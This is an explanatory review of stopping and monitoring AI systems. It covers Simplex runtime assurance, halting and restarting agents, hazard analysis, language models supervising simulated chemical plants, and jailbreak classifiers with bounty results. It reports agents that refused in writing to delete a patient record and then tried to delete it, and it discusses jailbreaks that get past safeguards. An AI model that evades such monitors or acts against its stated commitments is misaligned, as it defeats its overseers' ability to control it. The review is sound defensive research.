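The number of victims before detection depends mainly on how much the rate of harm has risen and how many harms go unreported. Rarer harms take longer to detect, but they affect about as many people before detection. Whether 16 victims is acceptable depends on the harm, since a company might accept 16 wrong refunds but not 16 fatal drug doses.

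Delayed harm is worse because people keep using the system before the first victims show symptoms. If the harm takes 30 days to appear and the chatbot has 1,000 interactions a day, the delay adds 30,000 interactions and about 6 victims. At 1,000,000 interactions a day, the company collects its 80,000 interactions in two hours, but the delay adds 30 million interactions and about 6,000 victims. Stopping the chatbot then doesn't help the people who have already followed its advice.

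A small loss spread over many people may never produce a signal. If an agent overcharges each of 1,000,000 customers by 10 cents, the total is $100,000, but few customers will complain. A trip that counts complaints would not fire, but one that compares total charges with total invoices might. Perez finds a similar weakness in the law. Existing institutions can stop a system once the harm is visible, but they do badly with small harms that must be stopped before they add up, and with catastrophes that are over before a court or agency can gather evidence.

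A sensor earlier in the chain can detect a problem after fewer people are harmed. Suppose that for every person harmed, the chatbot makes 100 errors that a pharmacist catches. The company can detect a doubling of those errors in about 800 interactions, probably before anyone is harmed. This works only if caught errors and harm rise together. A new failure mode could produce harmful advice that looks normal to the pharmacist, and the count of caught errors would not change.

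### The Simplex architecture

If engineers can calculate the last moment at which a system can be stopped safely, they can stop it before any harm occurs. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, uses this calculation to make a controller safe even though nobody can verify it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one form of runtime assurance, a general term for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and override unsafe ones.

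In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to identify recoverable states, from which a simple backup can still keep the car safe. If the backup is full braking, the car is recoverable when its distance from the wall is greater than v² / (2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration.

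The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like. A simple monitor checks the car's position and speed at short intervals, and the backup takes over if the car could leave the recoverable set before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long the interval is. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 56 metres to brake. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the car could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the backup has to take over with about 60 metres left.

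The proof that the car never hits the wall has two steps:

1. While the main controller is driving, it cannot take the car out of the recoverable set before the next check, because the monitor has already allowed for its worst possible command.
2. Once the backup is driving, the car stays in the recoverable set, because that is how engineers defined the set.

Neither step depends on why the main controller drove towards the wall, because the proof covers every command the controller could give. The cause might be a software fault, poor training or an attacker sending it instructions. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller, which is useful for AI systems that companies update often.

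The backup can be less capable than the main controller. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only needs a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety. For example, a car's backup can brake without knowing the route.

Engineers often can't calculate the full recoverable set for a complicated machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre at each check and tests whether it ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Small errors in the model matter more when the simulated manoeuvre is longer.

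Safety also reduces performance somewhat, because the main controller can operate only in the region where engineers have shown that the backup works. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, enlarged that region for mobile robots by letting the system choose among several backups. Their robots stayed safe both when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

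### When the cause matters again

The proof assumes that the sensor, the monitor and the backup work, and that the car behaves as the engineers' model predicts. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared. The car needs 225 metres to stop, but the monitor still waits until 60 metres remain. The proof still holds if a software fault makes the main controller accelerate the car, but it fails on ice because ice changes what the backup can achieve.

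The same is true of any cause that also affects the safety mechanism. Worn brakes weaken the backup, and a dirty sensor may make the wall seem 100 metres farther away than it is. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for a range of road conditions, but then the backup has to take over earlier, even on dry roads.

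Extra copies of a component can share its design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead. Engineers can also have the monitor reject implausible readings, but the Airbus A300's monitor rejected a real roll rate this way.

With Simplex, engineers do not need to list everything that could make the main controller misbehave, only what could affect the sensor, the monitor, the backup or the physics. For a car, the second list is much shorter.

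### Agents without a braking distance

Language-model agents have no equivalent of the braking formula, which uses only a car's position and speed to determine whether it can still stop. A company has no equation for working out which combinations of emails, file changes and payments it can still put right. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) calls adapting such ideas to language-driven controllers an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of industrial advice from language models, borrows the separation between an untrusted AI and an independent checker, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees.

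Yu and colleagues gave seven models four tasks. In one task, some models refused in writing to delete a patient's record, then read the database and tried to delete the record anyway. The researchers designed a supervisor that compares an agent's written statements with its actions, and ran it on recordings of the failures. It caught the violations and raised no false alarms on the harmless task. But they had designed it around those same failures, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

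Companies can make more of an agent's states recoverable by making its actions reversible. The system in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) lets an agent change a file only after checking that an independent, identical copy of the original exists. It does not rely on the agent having run a backup tool. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends simulating an action before running it, limiting the agent to capped and reversible commands, and grouping changes so that the system can undo them together.

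With such measures, something close to the Simplex argument works for files and databases, but not for emails, which nobody can reliably recall once the agent has sent them.

### After the halt

A halt prevents harm only if the system can stop in a safe state. An aeroplane cannot stand still as a car can, so Hobbs and colleagues give circling at a safe height as the equivalent. Some real stops have themselves caused damage. Perez notes that stopping a chemical process abruptly can cause the release it was meant to prevent, which is why operators shut such plants down in sequence.

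Stopping software partway through a task can also leave the system in a bad state. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent halted after it has deleted the old version of something but before it has created the new one. A halted agent may also leave a shared resource locked, so that other programs cannot use it. Nowaczyk proposes planning the halt in advance, so that the agent takes no further action, gives a short explanation and hands the case to a person.

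Halting a system does not undo effects that have already left it. By the time someone halts a coding agent, automated systems may have copied its faulty code into several products. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore counts quarantine as part of the halt, with staff tracing everything the agent has contributed since it was last known to be sound, removing it from every product, and checking it again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects as well as stopping it.

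The halt must also reach every copy of the agent and every program it has started. Carlucci and colleagues include the case where these keep running after the agent has stopped, and Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. All of this assumes that the system does not resist the stop, which is one reason the Singapore Consensus calls for a stop mechanism that operates outside the agent's own reasoning.

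Finally, someone has to decide when the system may run again. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control to the main controller as soon as the state is safe, from latched designs, which wait for a further condition, such as a person having assessed the problem. An unlatched design can work for the car, because the backup will brake again if necessary before any harm occurs. It is a poor choice for the paying agent, which could lose up to $20,000 each time it resumes before the daily cap fires. If the medical chatbot's company restarts it without finding the fault, about 16 more people will be harmed before the detector fires again.

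An outcome-triggered shutdown therefore only postpones the diagnosis. When a failure of oversight leads to losses, Carlucci and colleagues want the company to audit everything the agent did in that period, repair the harm and correct the design before the agent resumes. Perez finds that AI laws contain almost nothing about restarting.

Perez's example of an orderly restart followed a government order, not an automatic trip. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 after officials objected to a method of getting around its safeguards. Anthropic restored worldwide access on July 1, after training a classifier to block that method, in effect adding a new cause-specific monitor.

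### The objection from interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents happen when a system's controls do not keep it within safe limits, which can occur even when every component works as designed. She rejects the idea that accidents are mainly chains of component failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's model to AI.

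Suppose a trip halts the paying agent at noon, when it has paid half of the day's invoices. The accounting software requires confirmation for the whole batch, so it marks the batch as unpaid and reissues it. When the agent restarts, it pays the first half again. Because the trip, the accounting software and the agent all followed their specifications, a calculation based on each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) would not include this loss.

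The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that one event quickly leads to the next. Safety devices add parts and connections, so they can cause accidents of their own.

Leveson's approach also challenges the assumption that layers stay independent. Barrett and colleagues report Leveson's observation that controls often degrade as organizations become complacent. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this might happen at an AI company. One set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the monitor's alert thresholds and the rules for human review. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and give the same reviewers more code. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at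 once. This is a common-cause failure in which no component breaks, and testing one layer at a time could easily miss it.

### What hazard analyses ask of a halt

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that analysts start with the losses they want to avoid, map who controls what, and ask how each command could become unsafe. Like an outcome-triggered shutdown, STPA starts from the harm, but it then works back to the causes.

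For the command that halts an AI agent, Carlucci and colleagues found that overseers could fail to give it, give it when the agent was working normally, or give it too early or too late. They drew these requirements from their analysis:

- Overseers must be able to detect and interrupt a safety-relevant action before it is too late.
- Nothing in the deployment may prevent an emergency shutdown or a return to an earlier version.
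- If something does prevent it, the agent must take no more safety-relevant actions until staff have restored the ability to stop it.
- If the usual halt fails, the company must have another way to isolate the agent, such as cutting its network connection.

The published safety frameworks and laws reviewed describe a power to pause or restrict a model but do not identify who holds it. They do name an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit.

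Barrett and colleagues add that a company may know it should shut a system down and still not do it, because its revenue or an essential service depends on the system. This is an argument for an automatic trip, which removes the decision at the critical moment, although the company must still decide beforehand whether to install the trip and leave it switched on. Barrett and colleagues also expect some organizations to treat a long period without accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary.

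These analyses identify what could go wrong but don't estimate how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used a language model to draft about 250 scenarios, which they then checked. They had no operational data to confirm that any of the problems occur at a real company, and they deliberately did not rank the problems.

### The case for layers

An outcome-triggered layer works whether a failure or an interaction produced the danger. In the double-payment example, a daily cap would still halt the agent once the total passed the limit. Leveson's objection therefore weakens the calculation of remaining risk more than the case for having the cap. The objection applies fully to harms that no layer measures.

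*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer, however well built, can be enough for language-model agents, because the ways these agents can fail are open-ended. That is a good reason not to rely on one safeguard, but it does not address Perrow's point that each added safeguard brings new interactions.

It is better to keep each added layer simple and isolated, like the safety controllers that *Certified Control* (2021) describes. Such a layer is easier to verify and has fewer ways to interact with the rest of the system.

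Designers can include in a protection layer's specification the harm that the layer itself might do. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. For instance, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it. Its designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions to avoid causing others.

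The two schools also agree on much of the maintenance. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of each change to the system to stop controls from degrading. Chemical engineers already require both, as two of the seven attributes of an independent protection layer. Neither helps much if the same managers can relax every layer at once, so the layers must be independent in who may change their limits as well as in their sensors and wiring.

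Perez accepts something close to Perrow's premise, that failure is normal in complex and tightly coupled systems such as agentic AI, but draws a different conclusion. Perez wants several separate ways to stop a system, because any stop may come too late or reach only part of it, and plans to contain and repair the harm when none works.

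## Simulated chemical plants run with and without diagnosis

In two 2026 experiments, language models supervised simulated chemical plants that had their own automatic trips. The model had to deal with a disturbance before a trip halted the plant. One experiment also ran the same plant with a fixed set of rules for responding to alarms without diagnosing their cause, allowing a comparison of the plant's operation with and without diagnosis.

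### The Tennessee Eastman process

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of an industrial plant that control engineers have shared as a test case since 1993. Its main parts are a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper that purifies the product. According to *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), the reaction gives off a lot of heat and can run away because the heat speeds it up. The simulator shuts the plant down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kilopascals or 175°C, or if any of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

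Basic control consists of feedback loops that hold temperatures, pressures and levels at their set points. The published control scheme for this plant also includes composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and override loops, which cut production as the plant nears a limit. Alhazmi switched both off in the basic version, while a reference controller had both switched on.

The language model worked above basic control. The software called it when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, up to 12 times in an episode. Each time, the model received a summary of the plant's measurements, including how far each variable was from its limit and how soon it would get there. It replied with one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could:

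- change one of nine set points within fixed ranges
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25% or 50%
- do nothing
- order an orderly shutdown.

The model could not move a valve directly. A checker compared each action the model proposed with fixed limits. For changes to set points and for the two optional parts, the checker also simulated the next six hours with and without the action, and rejected the action if it would cause a trip, make one happen sooner or use up too much of the safety margin. The model could revise a rejected proposal once.

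Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. Five scenarios needed no intervention. In five dangerous ones, basic control let the pressure rise until the plant tripped. The other three required a change in the product mix that basic control could not deliver.

| Supervisor | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Trips | Episodes with a correct diagnosis |
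| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (basic control) | 24 | 15 | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 0 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 74% |

The main model, Sonnet 5 at high effort, named the cause at some point in all 15 dangerous episodes. Across the four configurations, however, better diagnosis was not associated with fewer trips, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the worst diagnoses but no trips.

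### Rules that ignored the cause

Alhazmi also replaced the language model with a short table of rules, keeping the same summary, actions and checker. The rules, which came from general practice in responding to alarms, were to cut production when the pressure is critical, switch on the optional parts when an alarm persists, and adjust the matching set point when a level alarm sounds. Alhazmi wrote them before the main experiment and did not tune them to individual scenarios.

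The rule table kept the plant within limits as well as the main model did, but it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes. Like an outcome-triggered shutdown, it acts without regard to the cause, but it keeps the plant running.

The selection of dangerous scenarios made the task easy for the rules in one respect. Alhazmi kept a scenario only if basic control tripped every time and the reference controller never did. The reference controller is basic control with the two optional parts switched on, so a rule that switches them on does most of what is needed to avoid a trip. Alhazmi accepts this, and adds that a situation for which engineers had prepared no response would be a harder test of a model's reasoning.

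The result therefore applies to plants where engineers have already built a response that works for a whole class of disturbances. In those plants, the supervisor must detect that a limit is near but rarely has to identify the cause.

### How good the diagnoses were

The score of 15 out of 15 is less impressive than it looks because Alhazmi counted an episode as correct if any of the model's diagnoses matched, and the model often gave wrong answers before the right one. Guessing at random from 12 labels, 12 times, would hit a single correct label in about 65% of episodes. Scoring only the final diagnosis gave consistently lower accuracy. The rule table scored 2 out of 15 under the same generous method, so the gap between the two is real, but the model's skill is hard to judge from these scores.

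The dangerous scenarios also varied little. Four of the five involved the same imbalance in the reactants, which occurred alone, in a milder form, at higher production, or together with a second disturbance. The fifth was a loss of feed at maximum production.

A harder test on the same simulated plant gave worse results. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven models, including Sonnet 5, data from 150 runs and asked them to assign each run to one of six classes. The models averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 83% for a simple statistical classifier. When the models also saw the classifier's answer, their accuracy rose to 77%. They still did worse than the classifier alone, mostly because they kept their own wrong answers when the classifier was right. Kim's models had no simulator to consult and no second try, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

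### Trips that followed a wrong diagnosis

Three of the 156 episodes under language models ended in a trip, and in all three the model had settled on a wrong cause.

At low effort, Sonnet 5 blamed a sticking valve when the actual problem was the reactant mix. It switched on the override loops and kept adjusting set points, but the mix stayed wrong and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the imbalance in the same episode, switched on the composition trims and cut production in stages, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. The correct diagnosis led the model to the right part, though the rule table reached the same result without a diagnosis.

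GLM-5.2 caused the second trip. The plant would have recovered by itself from a passing disturbance, but the model diagnosed several faults at once and intervened until the stripper ran too low. In the third case, GLM-5.2 first diagnosed the disturbance correctly and then changed its diagnosis.

The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, without causing serious harm in 41 of them. Still, a supervisor that can cause a trip adds demands on the protection layer as well as removing them.

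The checker made no difference to the main model's results. Alhazmi removed the simulation check and then the whole checker, and the plant stayed within limits in all 39 episodes each time. Alhazmi concludes that the model itself was responsible for the good decisions, which seems right. Alhazmi also calls the checker an independent protection layer, but the experiment does not establish this. The checker had rejected only three of the main model's proposals, all at or just beyond a fixed limit, so it faced almost no demands and its probability of failure on demand remains unknown.

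The checker's independence is also doubtful. The model could consult a simulation before proposing an action, and the checker used the same simulation to judge the proposal. The simulation did not include the true disturbance, so it could mislead both at once. In both of GLM-5.2's failures, the checker approved a series of actions that were each acceptable alone but together led to a trip.

### An acetone plant with 11 safety functions

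The second experiment tested how best to check a model's proposals. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated an imaginary plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, each with one pump running and one spare. It also has 11 independent safety functions like those of a safety instrumented system. Six stop the plant, and the other five take smaller steps, such as turning off the reactor's heater. The language models could not change or bypass any of these functions.

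Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios using ten faults, either alone or in combinations of two or three. They first ran each scenario without a model to find when the plant would trip, then kept the faults active until at least ten minutes after that time so that a model could not avoid the trip by waiting for the faults to pass.

Without a model, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, and total earnings across the 20 were $399,080 lower than they would have been without faults. About 90% of that loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures mostly reflect the number of stops.

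The researchers tried four small language models, none of them near the frontier in 2026, with five ways of checking a proposal:

- No check beyond whether the plant could carry out the command.
- A language-model judge, which was a second call to the same model.
- A simulation of the next 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant.
- Fixed rules from the group's ADMIT framework. The model had to cite evidence from a trusted log, name the hazard and list the steps of the procedure, and the rules then decided whether the action was permissible.
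- The same rules plus a simulation.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the first column of results, the model could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, it made a decision only when a new event occurred, such as an alarm.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
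| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every model prevented some stops, and the method of checking made little difference for Qwen3 and Mistral. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

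The largest differences are for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which had 13 stops with no check and 15 with a copy of itself as judge. In the repeated-decision runs with GPT-5 nano, the judge passed some actions that led to trips and blocked others that might have saved the plant. Unlike blocking a payment, blocking a repair is not usually safe here, because 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a stop if nobody acts.

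Fixed rules cut Llama's stops from 13 to 7, though perhaps not by catching bad actions. When a single pump failed, the model without the rules did nothing, while the model with them started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required format and the feedback may have helped the model produce a usable command. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the format and feedback from that of the checks.

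The simulated clock stopped during each decision, so none of these results account for how long the decisions took. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant trips after about seven minutes. Mistral with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds per decision, nearly all of that time. Detecting this fault had taken up to two minutes in a separate test, so in a running plant the decision would probably have come too late. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules needed 28 seconds.

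### Faults that only a stop could handle

Four of the 20 scenarios involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, alone or with other faults. Vyas and Mercangöz searched for a single action that would keep the plant within its limits for the next 30 minutes. They tried starting spare pumps, changing the feed rate, releasing pressure, using emergency cooling and changing temperature set points, but none worked. A combination of actions might have worked, but a supervisor limited to one action would have to stop the plant in at least these four scenarios.

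In those four scenarios, the supervisor could not have kept the plant running even if it had identified the fault correctly. The best it could do was ask for help or carry out an orderly shutdown.

Yet the scoring treats these stops as failures. Alhazmi likewise counts both trips and orderly shutdowns as failures, because a shutdown interrupts production and carries its own risks. Both studies therefore measure availability, the plant's ability to keep running, as well as safety. A supervisor that recognized a hopeless situation and shut the plant down early would score no better than one that let the plant run into a trip.

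It is also hard to tell from the counts whether the trips prevented harm. Alhazmi's simulation ends at the trip, and OperAItor's count of stops includes damage and failures of the simulation software, although the researchers recorded these separately. Both experiments do measure how often a supervisor prevents demands on the protection layer, to use the term from layers of protection analysis. Alhazmi's main model and the rule table each reduced the demands from 15 to none.

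### What a diagnosis adds to production

A diagnosis may be more useful for keeping production going. Cutting production relieves many kinds of trouble, but knowing the cause sometimes allows a response that loses less output. For example, if a pump has failed, starting the spare can restore the full flow.

An earlier study, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), simulated a reactor whose cooling surfaces had become fouled. The controls kept opening the cooling valve further, but the temperature kept rising. A language model that knew the fault reduced the feed, so the reactor produced less heat and could keep running at lower output. If the model found no acceptable plan in time, the system switched to a fixed fallback. Vyas and colleagues conclude that checks and repeated attempts cannot make up for not knowing where a fault is, but this is partly an inference, because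 their monitoring software supplied the fault in every run.

Neither of the two main experiments shows that diagnosis increased production. Compared with the reference controller, which makes no diagnosis, Alhazmi's main model kept the pressure slightly lower but fed the plant about 19% less reactant. Engineers had tuned the controller for this plant's economics, while the model's instructions put safety first.

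OperAItor was not compared with a rule table. A failed pump in that plant sets off its own alarm, so a rule to start the spare might have handled the single pump failures. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, say that a language model is the wrong tool when existing rules already cover the problem, when the faults are few enough for a fixed response, or when the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds.

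The case for diagnosis is stronger when faults resemble each other or need opposite responses. In one OperAItor scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. An unchecked model lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant tripped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulation check, the system reduced the feed and the flow back to the column, and the drum's liquid lasted until the leak ended. However, the check simulated each action on a copy of the plant that already included the leak, and a real plant's simulator would include it only if somebody had found it.

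Alhazmi's scenarios with a new product mix show that leaving a number out of the model's summary can matter more than leaving out a diagnosis. In one scenario, the main model took no action in any of the three episodes, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from its target. The summary listed the target and the measurement side by side but not the difference between them. Once Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the mix to within 0.2 points of the target.

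### Chosen faults and working sensors

The researchers chose the faults in both experiments, so neither includes a failure mode that nobody had thought of. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge in *From Detection to Action* that a simulator can test responses only to faults that somebody has already modelled. The engineered responses were also specific to these plants, since a rule table that switches on composition trims is useless in a plant that has none.

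The samples are also small. Alhazmi's three versions of each scenario differ only in measurement noise. Even if the 15 dangerous episodes were independent, 15 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18%, which is too high for the lowest safety integrity level.

In both simulations, the trips responded to the plant's true state, which gave them an unrealistic advantage. In OperAItor, one fault makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The ordinary controls act on that false reading, but the safety functions still receive the correct pressure. A real trip has its own sensors, which can drift, clog or share a fault with the controls. The simulations exclude that common-cause failure by design, so they cannot show how often it would leave a plant without protection.

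## Language and vision models: watching outputs against watching inputs and reasoning

The trips in the simulated plants compared a pressure or a liquid level with a limit. No instrument measures harm in a chatbot's answer, so a monitor has to judge from text whether the answer is dangerous. In tests on chatbots, monitors of answers have worked well even against new kinds of attack, but the best ones now read the question too. For agents, monitors that read a model's written reasoning have caught far more than monitors that read only its actions. Monitoring is harder with newer models, for both chatbots and agents.

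### Classifiers that stop an answer partway

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Nobody can list every jailbreak in advance, so a monitor that ignores the cause of a failure is useful here. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models.

The system has two language-model classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The output classifier sees only the answer, so its score for a given answer doesn't depend on the prompt.

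Developers define harm in a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. A constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes sample questions and answers for each rule, software translates and rewords them, and the developers train the classifiers on the results.

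Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

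An improved version, trained on the chemical-weapons constitution, was much more practical. Sharma and colleagues attacked it with thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from its training. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% against the guarded model. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%.

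A failure rate just under 5% would be within the band for safety integrity level 1. But this comparison makes the classifiers look safer than they are, because attackers, unlike reactor faults, can keep trying until something works. If each jailbreak had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64% chance that at least one worked, and could then reuse it. The search for universal jailbreaks is therefore a better test than the average success rate.

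### What the input and output classifiers each added

Sharma and colleagues also took a random sample of prompts from the bounty programme and measured how many succeeded as they added each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the undefended model gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that the original request was lost.

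The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other two defences. A company adding a layer needs this figure, but few studies of AI safeguards provide it. The figure does not show that checking outputs works better than checking inputs. The input classifier by itself stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the comparison does not include an output classifier without an input classifier.

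Output classifiers did even better on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data than on familiar kinds. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new prompts did not necessarily produce answers unlike those in the training data, and some of the jailbreaks made the guarded model write worse answers, which probably looked more suspicious. The first reason is also the general argument for outcome-triggered protection, which is that new causes often lead to familiar harms.

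Harmful answers also have to be stopped in time. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the classifiers missed 3.3% and stopped another 1.2% only after the user could have read something harmful. During the bounty programme, a software flaw delayed the stop after the output classifier had flagged an answer, letting users receive up to 128 more tokens.

### Reading the answer together with the question

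An output classifier that checks answers without the user's questions can miss harmful answers, because some look innocent out of context. An attacker can exploit this by influencing the text that the classifier reads. A car's braking monitor has the same problem when its sensor is dirty, but the dirt lands there by chance.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer in the context of the question. This classifier still responds mainly to the answer and uses the question to interpret it.

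This "exchange classifier" took 50% more computation to run than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to reduce it. In their final system, a probe of the guarded model's internal activity checks every exchange. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

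Paid attackers tested each version with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
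| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear. The gain in protection is less certain because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, Anthropic also changed the underlying models and the bounty rules between tests.

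Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly announced that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but that every system they tested was still vulnerable.

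False trips do much less harm here than in a chemical plant. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 1,000,000 conversations a day would refuse 500 of them. If ten were real attempts to get weapons information and the classifier caught them all, 98% of the refusals would be false, but each would withhold only one answer. The harm is uneven, however. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for harmless chemistry questions.

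### Harmful text and harm in the world

All these tests began with a definition of the harm. A classifier for chemical weapons may stop a dangerous answer whatever prompt led to it, but it isn't designed to stop an answer that persuades a patient to give up a necessary medicine. Developers can add a rule and retrain the classifier fairly quickly, but only after someone notices the new harm.

The classifiers also evaluate content, not its effects. The same instructions may be useless to one reader and enough for another to make a weapon. Even grading the content was difficult. Sharma and colleagues think many of the highest-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, because the method rewarded long answers with a lot of loosely related detail.

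Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to relate their results to real-world harm. They assumed that making a weapon takes 50 steps and that an amateur with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each one. The best attacker in the bounty programme obtained full detail on about 60% of questions and, on a cautious assumption, partial detail on the rest. With that level of help, the amateur's chance of success would fall to about 77% per step. They estimate that the chance of completing all 50 steps would fall by a factor of about 100,000.

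They offer this as an illustration, which assumes that the steps are independent and that the amateur cannot notice a mistake and try again. With ten steps instead of 50, the same assumptions give a factor of only about eight. The tests are good evidence that the classifiers withhold certain text, but weak evidence of how much harm that prevents.

### Training a model to interrupt itself

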